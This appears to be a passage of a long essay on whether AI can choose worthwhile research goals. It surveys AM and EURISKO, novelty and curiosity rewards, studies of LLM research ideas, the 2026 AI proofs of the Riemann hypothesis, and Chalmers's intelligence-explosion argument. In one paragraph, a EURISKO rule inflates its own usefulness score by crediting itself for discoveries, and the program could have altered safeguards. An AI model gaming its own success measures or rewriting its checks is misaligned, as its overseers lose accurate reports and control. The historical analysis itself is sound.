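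The failures in the shadow evaluations don't settle the matter. David Africa, who graded the paper on personality, noticed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as it discarded them. That could mean current models lack something important. But the agents also forgot instructions and misjudged how much time they had, ordinary weaknesses that better training or software might correct. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgment or had simply become stuck on their first approach.

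Much depends on whether developers can reward good choices during training, which AI reviewers might make possible. In the shadow evaluations, another AI agent reviewed the agents' drafts many times. It never recommended acceptance and found many of the same faults as the human graders. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could bring rapid progress through reinforcement learning. They can't tell whether this one was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same recommendations. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. A better test would be to see whether the reviewers could tell good papers from bad ones in a mixed set.

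Even a reliable reviewer of finished papers would not be enough, because a researcher has to choose a question before knowing how the work will turn out. Developers could instead reward a model for proposing ideas that resemble papers that later became influential. Jaffe and Sherburn mention that researchers have tested models this way. But such a reward would favor anticipating what other researchers would find interesting and give no credit for a good question that nobody pursued.

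The speed of progress on TasteVal therefore can't be used to predict when AI will be good at choosing problems. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that if this part of taste improves more slowly than the parts they measured, forecasts based on their results will overestimate the speed of progress. TASTE provides a single early measurement of problem choice, on a small set of proposals in one field, so it cannot show a trend.

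## Can a program invent worthwhile goals of its own?

In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, a model chooses between two existing research proposals. A system that set its own goals would also have to come up with the proposals. Programs have been generating their own problems since the 1970s, and language models can now write thousands of research ideas in a day. The hard part is telling which ones are worth pursuing. Every method so far either relies on human judgment for this or replaces it with a measure that can fail badly.

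### What makes a goal creative

A program can easily find a new goal that nobody assigned. For example, it could pick a random number and look for every book with that many commas, which quite possibly nobody has ever tried. A creative goal must also be worth pursuing, and such goals are much harder to find.

Margaret Boden, a British philosopher who used computer programs to study human creativity, also made value part of her definition of creativity. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, separates ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that nobody has had before, and describes three ways of reaching either kind. Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploration looks for what the rules of an accepted style of thinking allow, and Boden thought that even Mozart spent most of his time on it. Transformation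 changes one of the rules so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. For example, chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé suggested that benzene was a ring.

BACON, a family of programs begun in the 1970s, shows how a program can make discoveries without choosing its aim. The programs worked out Ohm's law, Kepler's third law and several others from old experimental data, but their programmers had told them to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest. Boden says they were "spoon-fed with the relevant questions". Galileo and others had taken the bigger step of asking whether mathematics could describe physical events at all.

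New aims also differ from subgoals, such as writing tests while an agent repairs a program, because a new aim would still be worth pursuing if someone canceled the original task.

But subgoals can become goals in their own right. For centuries, mathematicians tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms, and some assumed it was false and looked for a contradiction, which they never found. In the nineteenth century, a few mathematicians realised that the strange geometry they had been exploring was worth studying for its own sake. This change depended as much on reassessing the value of the results as on finding new ones.

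### AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematics

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, completed a program called AM that chose its own mathematical problems. Lenat gave it about a hundred elementary concepts, such as sets and lists, and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It had no particular theorem to prove. It worked as follows:

1. AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept. Each task had a score based on the reasons for doing it.
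2. AM took the task with the highest score and applied the relevant rules.
3. Some rules made new concepts by changing or combining old ones. Others looked for patterns or rated how interesting a concept was.
4. Interesting results suggested further tasks, which AM added to the list.

*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) traces how this process led to prime numbers. When some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, one rule made the overlap a new concept. AM identified numbers with only one pair of factors, such as 7 (1 and 7), and made them a concept. Another rule applied familiar operations to anything AM had found interesting. AM added primes together, got the even numbers, and proposed that every even number is a sum of primes. This is a form of Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

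Nobody had told Lenat's program AM to investigate prime numbers, and they are worth investigating. But mathematicians already knew about primes, and Lenat had written the rules by which AM rated them interesting.

AM then produced less and less of value. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, gives an explanation that suggests the early successes were partly luck. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of the concept. To generalise "set of sets", AM could replace "set" with "list" in the test and see what the new test picked out. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small changes like this often gave a meaningful concept. As AM built new concepts from earlier ones, the tests grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changing them rarely led to anything useful.

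AM also needed new rules for each new subject, since rules that work well for sets may be little help with primes. Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, thought AM's inability to find such rules was its ultimate limitation. They also asked "where the meaning really resides" in a concept that a program discovers. Haase describes a case where much of the meaning came from Lenat. AM arrived at arithmetic by replacing every item in a list with the same symbol, so that only the list's length mattered. Lenat recognised these lists as numbers and named them "Numbers". The rule that produced them never worked again, because it could not start from its own results.

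Outsiders could not easily tell how much AM had done by itself. In *AM: a case study in AI methodology*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. They saw this as a common fault in AI research, which often produced striking programs without stating the theory behind them clearly enough for others to build on. The obscurity also makes it harder to judge how much credit AM deserves, because a program has found a goal for itself only if its programmer did not, perhaps unknowingly, write rules that led straight to it.

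### EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own rules

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated its rules as concepts, so it could change them the same way it changed mathematical ideas. At first the new rules were nearly always useless, because each rule was a long piece of code. Over several years, Lenat split the rules into many small labelled parts, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. After that, small changes to the rules often made sense.

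In 1981 EURISKO won a national tournament of a space war game called Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet. Most players brought about 20 large ships. After many simulated battles, EURISKO settled on 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

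EURISKO was good at finding loopholes. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and EURISKO 40%. Every morning he went through the night's results, removed rules he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He had also directed the program to work on games, where a design was good if it won battles. EURISKO's inventions were therefore surprising subgoals rather than new aims. In mathematics, which had no such test, it evaluated about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting. People who checked them agreed, but EURISKO found no powerful new rules for the subject.

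One of EURISKO's rules shows what can happen when a program has access to its own standards. The rule had reached almost the highest possible score for usefulness, and Lenat could not see why. He found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO's rules could have altered any safeguard he wrote in the same way, so he had to keep some control over what counted as success by putting a small part of the code where they could not change it.

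### Rewarding curiosity, novelty and interest

Later researchers looked for a rule that would work in any subject. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber, who went on to design the Gödel machine, proposed that a program should reward itself for making progress in learning. In a later version of the idea, the reward is

reward = *C*<sub>old</sub> − *C*<sub>new</sub>,

where *C*<sub>old</sub> is the number of bits the program needed to store its observations before it learned something, and *C*<sub>new</sub> is the number it needs to store the same observations afterwards. Suppose that a program records whether a light is on or off a thousand times, and that the light simply alternates. At first the record takes 1,000 bits. Once the program has spotted the pattern, the record might take 20, so the reward is 980. Watching the light for longer earns almost nothing, because there is nothing left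 to learn. A thousand coin tosses also earn nothing, because there is no pattern to find. The program is therefore drawn to things that it does not yet understand but can learn.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley removed the goal altogether. In novelty search, which they introduced in 2008, a program keeps whatever differs most from what it has already tried. The novelty of a new attempt is its average distance from the *k* most similar earlier ones:

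novelty = (*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *d*<sub>*k*</sub>) / *k*.

Researchers compared two ways of rewarding simulated robots in a maze with dead ends close to the exit. When they rewarded robots for getting nearer to the exit, the robots got stuck in the dead ends, and only 3 of 40 runs succeeded. When they rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new, 39 of 40 runs succeeded. Rewarding novelty worked well because a maze has a limited number of places to end up, and a robot has to navigate better to reach the remaining ones.

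Mathematics has no walls of this kind. Suppose that a program invents sets of whole numbers from 1 to 20, and that the distance between two sets is the count of numbers that belong to only one of them. A new set's novelty is its average distance from the sets the program already has, which are the even numbers and the squares (1, 4, 9 and 16). The primes differ from the even numbers by 16 and from the squares by 12, so their novelty is 14. Adding 15 to the primes increases the distances to 17 and 13 and the novelty to 15, so a list of primes with an error in it scores higher than the correct list. There are more than a million possible sets, so the program could go on for a very long time producing sets that differ from one another but interest nobody.

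Schmidhuber's reward would favour the real primes, because storing 15 as an exception takes extra bits. But the reward can also lead a program into dull work, such as learning to add three-digit numbers, then four-digit numbers, then five-digit numbers, making a little progress each time.

In 2023 Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Jeff Clune tried to solve this problem by asking a language model. Their method, OMNI, measures how fast an agent is improving at each available task. It also tells a language model which tasks the agent can already do, and asks which of the others would be interesting. The chance of picking a task is then

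chance of picking a task ∝ learning progress × interest,

where interest is 1 if the model calls the task interesting and close to 0 if it does not. The researchers tried this in a simple game in which players gather materials and make tools, and they added many dull tasks, such as collecting the same material several times over. Agents trained with OMNI learned more of the worthwhile tasks than agents that used learning progress alone.

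Clune has since co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to work on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he calls open-ended algorithms risky because they "are creative, can surprise us, and produce endless discovery". OMNI can choose a sensible next task, but its language model learned what is interesting from human writing, so it is least likely to recognise a good goal that people have not yet learned to value. For example, a model trained on the chemistry of Kekulé's day might well have rejected his idea that a molecule could be a ring.

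### Do language models have good research ideas?

In 2009 Boden thought that combining ideas was the hardest kind of creativity for computers, because no program had an adult's store of knowledge. Language models now have a far larger store than any adult, and they combine ideas easily.

In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford ran the best-known test of AI-generated research ideas, recruiting more than 100 researchers in language processing. Some wrote ideas on seven set topics, and others rated those ideas alongside an AI agent's without knowing which were which. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the agent read related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The reviewers rated the agent's ideas as more novel than the researchers' ideas.

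In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned one idea each to 43 researchers, 24 from the AI agent and 19 from people. The researchers worked for an average of 103 hours to carry out their idea and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives average scores out of 10 for these 43 ideas.

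| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The researchers who worked on AI ideas spent somewhat less time on them (94 hours against 113), although reviewers thought both groups had followed their ideas equally faithfully. The study is good evidence that the AI ideas looked better as proposals than they turned out to be. It is weaker evidence about current models, since the agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

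The reviewers were also poor at predicting how ideas would turn out. In most cases, an idea's score beforehand was only weakly related to its score afterwards, and the AI ideas that seemed most exciting tended to turn out slightly less exciting than the rest. If experts cannot predict which ideas will work, training a model to please them will not teach it to do so.

Newer models still favour particular kinds of idea. For each of 11,683 published papers, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found four to eight earlier papers that it probably drew on. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas set out mainly to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the published papers. The models' ideas were much less likely than the published papers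 to start from an unexplained result or an overlooked failure.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The prompt asked them to find gaps across a set of papers, which encourages answers that connect those papers. The human ideas had also been through months of work and peer review, while the models' ideas were first attempts. But the prompt alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference, which fits Boden's categories well. Models trained on vast amounts of text tend to combine existing ideas. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly reports that models were good at recombining existing knowledge and seemed less able to produce transformative ideas.

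### Do models keep having the same ideas?

A program can generate good ideas and still be a poor source of goals if the ideas are all alike. In the 2024 study, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the agent generated for a topic were distinct. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that scoring ideas individually cannot reveal this problem. A thousand ideas may each be new to the published literature and still follow the same few templates. If many laboratories used the same models to choose projects, their research could become narrower even as each project looked more original.

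Using different models may not add much variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They represented the meaning of each answer as a vector (a list of numbers) and measured similarity on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company gave identical answers when asked for a motto for a social media page about success.

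These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison, because any two answers to the same request will have something in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real, but the scores exaggerate it. Nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be.

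Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the original study's most famous example, a request for a metaphor about time. Of 750 answers from 15 recent models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Many people would probably think of a river too, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried. Other answers compared time to a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, and changing the prompt made the answers more varied. Models can therefore produce less obvious ideas, but someone has to ask for them and pick out the good ones.

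### Does a worthwhile aim need someone who means it?

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) argues that AI lacks something more basic than variety. He writes that art "results from making a lot of choices". A writer makes perhaps 10,000 choices in a 10,000-word story, whereas someone who types a 100-word prompt makes about 100. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging other writers' choices, which makes the result bland, or by copying one writer's style, which makes it derivative. Chiang thinks artistry lies in how large and small choices affect each other, and he rejects the idea that only the large ones are important.

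Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, replies that many great artists deliberately gave up control. One Dada artist dropped strips of paper and pasted them where they landed, and Salvador Dalí fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones. Judging art by the number of choices would also rank an Impressionist painting below a more detailed academic one. These examples refute the idea that more choices make better art, but in each case a person decided that chance was worth trying and that the result was worth keeping. Wong himself regards AI as a tool for artists, not as an artist.

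The river metaphors give some support to Chiang's point about averages, at least for what models write by default, but they do not show that a model can never do better. Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agrees that AI was writing poor poetry at the time but does not think the technology itself makes good art impossible.

Chiang also argues that language requires an intention to communicate and that ChatGPT has none, however good its output, because it "feels nothing and desires nothing". An apology matters because the person means it, even if millions of people have used the same words, and for Chiang a novel is likewise an act of communication between its author and its readers. He remained sceptical in *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art*, a 2025 interview with Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, where he found it hard to imagine AI helping writers to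 do good work.

If he is right, machines cannot do some kinds of writing, because the value of that writing depends on who is speaking. The argument is much weaker for mathematics and science. A proof is valid whether or not anyone wanted to find it, and a question can be good whether or not anyone wanted to ask it. If a program with no feelings had been the first to ask whether molecules could be rings, chemists would have had just as much reason to look into it.

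A program can also pursue an aim without wanting anything in Chiang's sense. Agents already work towards goals for days and drop approaches that fail, whether or not they feel anything. Chiang's remark about large and small choices may matter more, because people often discover what they are trying to do while they are doing it, as the mathematicians who studied the parallel postulate did. If people hand over all the detailed work and keep only the choice of goals, they may have fewer chances to find new goals.

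### Who decides that a goal was worthwhile?

Boden thought that science alone could not settle whether an idea is creative, because creative ideas must be valuable and value depends on social judgments. Those judgments can be wrong for a long time. Ignaz Semmelweis's colleagues reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands. People might respond the same way to an equally good idea from a program, and a developer who trained the program on that response would teach it to stop producing such ideas.

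A program sometimes produces a result that is valuable for reasons the program does not measure. Boden describes an experiment at the University of Sussex in which researchers used simulated evolution to design oscillating electronic circuits. One circuit turned out to be a primitive radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor. The researchers had not asked for a radio, and the program could not identify one, so they had to notice it themselves.

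A system might get better at judging research ideas by learning from the results of testing them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* notes that Si and colleagues suggested using the outcomes of experiments to improve later ideas. This is becoming more practical as agents take over carrying ideas out. Developers could let a system choose hundreds of projects, finish them all, and train it on which ones succeeded. It would probably learn to avoid ideas that seem promising but fail when tested. But someone would still have to define success, and even a successful experiment may not show that anyone needs the method.

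Developers could instead wait to see which results others build on, but this is less reliable if most of the others are also AI systems. Agents with the same training might take up one another's projects simply because they have the same tastes.

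## Does solving famous open problems show that AI can set the aims of mathematics?

In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. People had posed all of them, one as long ago as 1859, so the results are very strong evidence that AI can solve set problems but little evidence about whether it can find new ones worth solving. These two skills are easier to tell apart in mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm the answer, than in most subjects, where experts have to judge both the question and the answer.

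### What AI proved in 2026

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann posed the most famous of these problems. Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula predicts roughly how many there are up to any number *x*. Up to a million, it predicts about 78,628, and the true figure is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large this error can become. It is equivalent to the claim that, for some constant *C* and all large *x*,

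error ≤ *C* × √*x* × log *x*.

The primes never stray far from the predicted pattern. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) explains that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results by assuming the hypothesis was true.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. By the next day, the organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for people to read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that this version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

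OpenAI had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October. It allows the error to grow faster, as long as the error stays below some fixed power of *x* with an exponent less than 1, such as *x*<sup>0.99</sup>. This was one of 377 results the company announced on the same day. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says that most of the consequences of the full hypothesis follow from the weaker one.

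A third problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that it does not. Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher, reports that 10,000 agents produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, and estimates that one person would need about 4,000 years of full-time thinking to match that. Rumours about the origins of the proof circulated among mathematicians before the announcement, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

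Famous successes can give a misleading picture of how often AI succeeds, because companies rarely announce their failures. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a more controlled test called First Proof. Working mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never posted online. Experts then refereed answers from four AI systems that used models publicly available in May 2026. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced an acceptable solution, usually for tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. AI can therefore solve a good share of ordinary research problems as well as famous ones, but people chose the problems in both cases.

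### Ord's argument that proof is only part of mathematics

In August 2026, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that mathematicians would still have important work even if AI took over proof completely. Computers have already taken over numerical calculation, on which eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives, and over the past 40 years software has automated much of the routine work of rearranging formulas. Ord considers proof the next stage. He places beyond it the work of asking the right questions and, most important of all, opening new fields, which give mathematicians new concepts to ask questions with.

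One of his examples is probability theory, which began in the seventeenth century. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about an old puzzle. Suppose two players stake 32 coins each, and the first to win three rounds takes all 64. They have to stop when one leads by two rounds to one. How should they divide the coins? Pascal reasoned that if the leader won the next round, he would take all 64, and if he lost, the score would be level and he would be due 32. The leader is therefore sure of 32 and has an even chance of the other 32, so he should get 48.

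The answer mattered much less than the idea behind it, now called expectation, which is the average of the possible results weighted by how likely each one is. People could then ask what a fair price for insurance would be, or how far to trust a measurement. A program asked only to divide the coins could have answered "48" without discovering probability theory. Ord points out that nothing fundamental had prevented people in antiquity from inventing it.

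To show why good questions are hard to find, Ord imagines a machine that can prove any true statement in a microsecond. It would still need to know which statements to try. There are about 10<sup>136</sup> possible lines of 80 symbols, if each symbol is one of 50. By the time the last stars burn out, perhaps 100 trillion years from now, the machine would have tried only about 10<sup>27</sup> of them. Judging each question quickly would not help either. A mathematician has to arrive at good questions without considering more than a tiny fraction of the bad ones.

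This rules out checking every possible statement in turn, but language models skip nearly all the nonsense because they have learned from human mathematics which statements are likely. Ord accepts that models can already produce many conjectures, and doubts only that the conjectures are any good.

Ord also tries to measure how much of a discovery lies in the question. A yes-or-no question contains all the information in the resulting theorem except one bit, the answer. This is true, but it is a poor guide to how much work remains. Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and finding the remaining bit took 167 years. Ord's measure also gives a very different result if the question is to find a proof, because the answer then includes the information needed to specify the proof. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which can be stated in one sentence, filled 17 million lines.

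His main claim does not depend on these calculations. He writes that there is "very little evidence either way" about whether today's systems can find good questions. Researchers have no good benchmark for this skill, and developers have no good training data or automatic reward for teaching it. He accepts that AI may acquire it anyway, perhaps very soon.

### Patel's reply

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, answered Ord in November 2026 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He agrees that AI has made most of its progress on the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify. But he argues that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem even though it could not ask powerful questions or find new fields. He also argues that this limitation matters less in AI research, where the equivalent of working through a list of conjectures would be enormously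 valuable. This is part of his case that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

The first half of the reply is right that people posed the problems, but it goes too far in assuming that AI lacks the ability to choose them. Ord had said that there was little evidence either way, and a system working on an assigned problem has no chance to show whether it could have chosen a better one.

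Work on an assigned problem can still lead a system to other problems. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function (the inputs at which it equals zero) lie on a single line. Claude failed to prove this, but it raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. This was a worthwhile result that nobody had asked for, but mathematicians had been working on that figure for decades, so Claude had not found a new aim for the subject.

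### Did the proofs contain new ideas?

If AI had needed to invent a new theory to solve these problems, the proofs would be better evidence that it can do the work Ord describes. For centuries, mathematicians who solved hard problems tended to develop theories too, as Pascal and Fermat did. Tao, who calls theory building at least as important as problem solving, thinks AI may separate the two.

The quasi-Riemann proof is the best-studied case, and it supports him. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, described it as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Finding those connections was a great achievement that had eluded every human expert, but in Margaret Boden's terms it looks like combinational rather than transformational creativity.

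It is too early to say the same of the full Riemann proof. Shortly after the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The proof's seventeen million lines could contain an important new concept that nobody has noticed, or an enormous number of routine steps. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge's view that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". Alpöge also said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that he contributed more at earlier stages. If the proof does contain a new concept, it may therefore be hard to tell whether it came from Alpöge or Claude.

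Some philosophers would not call the AI's Riemann result a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. This definition seems too strict, because the Lean code establishes that the hypothesis is true whether or not anyone can follow it. But they are right that mathematicians want more than a list of true statements. Tao makes a similar point without objecting to the word "proof". He thinks the most valuable stage comes after publication, when mathematicians find the "right proof rather than its first proof", connect it to other results and put it in textbooks.

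That work has begun quickly, with much help from AI. McBurnett describes how Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the Riemann proof in about 300,000 lines, about 1/58 of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, directed three AI systems to write a 265-page explanation and then a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to similar hypotheses about other number systems, although its result still depends on three published theorems.

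Mathematicians have taken up a method that AI helped to find. This is evidence against the idea that AI only supplies answers, since a method can be useful for problems its inventors never considered. It is weaker evidence that AI can choose questions, because extending a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to its close relatives is the obvious next step, and mathematicians had stated those hypotheses long before.

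Older and more direct evidence shows that a program can produce a question mathematicians find worth answering. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti that made conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. One was that the average number of steps between two points in a connected graph is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no two joined directly. Fan Chung proved this in 1988. Unlike the prime numbers that AM rediscovered, the conjecture was new. But Graffiti compared quantities that people had already defined, so it produced new questions within an existing field rather than opening a new one.

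Language models might also make so many results available that new questions become visible. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, two MIT academics whom McBurnett quotes, expect AI to help by "enlarging the space in which new questions can be asked". Mathematicians would still need to notice those questions, or train systems to do so.

### Is AI research better suited to solving set problems?

In the second half of his reply, Patel argues that mathematics and AI development value different things. Mathematicians care about a puzzle, such as how many pairs among *n* points can be exactly one unit apart, mainly because it may lead to new theories. AI companies want methods that train better models or train them more cheaply, and will use a method that works even if nobody knows why. Patel adds that AI progress over the past 15 years has required little new theory, and he is largely right. AlphaEvolve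 and AIDE², for example, made useful gains just by searching for higher scores.

Patel's main example is the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that underlies today's language models. He reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier. Researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a good way to pass information across long sequences. A system that kept combining known ideas and testing the results might therefore have found the transformer sooner.

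The example supports Patel less than it seems to. The right ideas are easy to pick out after someone has combined them, and a system in 2015 would have had many other combinations to try. Also, the transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation. Other researchers then trained transformers to predict huge amounts of ordinary text, hoping to produce systems that could do many kinds of work. This new aim, which a better translation score would not have suggested, changed the field at least as much as the design did.

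Patel also compares the value of results in the two fields without giving enough weight to how hard they are to check. Once a proof passes Lean, the result remains established, and checking it takes little time compared with finding it. A training method that works on a small model may not carry over cleanly to a large one, as in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, and a full-scale test can take weeks. AI companies may gain more than mathematicians from each solved problem, but they can't confirm solutions nearly as easily.

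None of this refutes Ord's argument, which was about mathematics. AI could greatly speed up AI research by solving the problems it is given, while people still decide what mathematics should be about.

### Two tests of deeper originality

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed two tests that demand more than solving a known problem. The first is to invent a game as good as Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies that people had not found in more than 2,000 years of play. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis called this a novel idea but said there were further levels of creativity. AlphaGo found new ways to win a game whose rules and goal people had invented.

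Programs have already invented games that people enjoy. In 2007 a program called Ludi, written by Cameron Browne, produced Yavalath, in which a player wins by getting four pieces in a row but loses by getting three in a row first. To match Go, a game would need to have simple rules and still reward a lifetime of study. Developers could measure part of this automatically, for example by training programs to play the game and counting the distinct levels of skill that emerge, but not whether people would still find it beautiful after playing it for years. Inventing such a game would show that a system can create something of lasting value when no existing score defines that value, but not that it can choose its own aims, because Hassabis would have asked it for a game.

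Hassabis's other proposal is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, reports that he calls this the Einstein Test. Many of the ideas and observations it would need existed in 1911. Einstein had already argued that the effects of gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable over small regions, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, by about a hundredth of a degree per century. The system would have to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time instead of as a force, and find the right equations.

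Passing would be strong evidence that AI can do what Boden called transformation, since physicists had to give up a basic assumption to accept the theory. A failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train today's models, and a system might fail for lack of data. Developers would also have to keep every later text out of the training data and avoid giving hints in their instructions, which is difficult when they already know the answer.

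Telling an AI system to find a theory of gravity that fits Einstein's earlier work on space and time would give it the question that Einstein had chosen for himself. To test whether it could choose an aim, researchers would have to give it the physics of 1911 without mentioning gravity and see what it decided to work on.

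## Is intelligence a single capacity that can be raised?

In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove, but the little evidence available suggests that they still judge research proposals less well than experienced researchers do. If these are separate abilities, a machine could become far better than people at one and stay worse at the other. Good's definition excludes such a machine, but anyone whose argument starts from a narrower machine has to explain why its other abilities would improve along with its skill at design. One possible explanation is that all these abilities depend on a single capacity, intelligence, which each machine could raise in its successor.

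### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument so that critics could see which step they had to reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

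1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise allows for "defeaters", such as a war that stops research or a decision not to build the next machine. Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend. Machine learning is one example, because developers can improve the training algorithm or train for longer. Copying a human brain in software would not qualify, because a more accurate copy would be no cleverer than the original.

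The third premise contains Good's loop. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine could build one 10% more intelligent than itself, 49 generations would produce a hundredfold increase. Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious threat to this thesis.

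The thesis also depends on how people measure intelligence. If five successive machines score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, each is twice as intelligent as the last. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the growth looks steady rather than explosive. Chalmers limits the argument to scales that fit people's intuitive idea of intelligence, but people can't tell by intuition whether one machine is twice as intelligent as another or only slightly more so. Counting achievements, such as diseases cured or theorems proved, would give firmer numbers but would produce many scales instead of one.

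### The argument without intelligence

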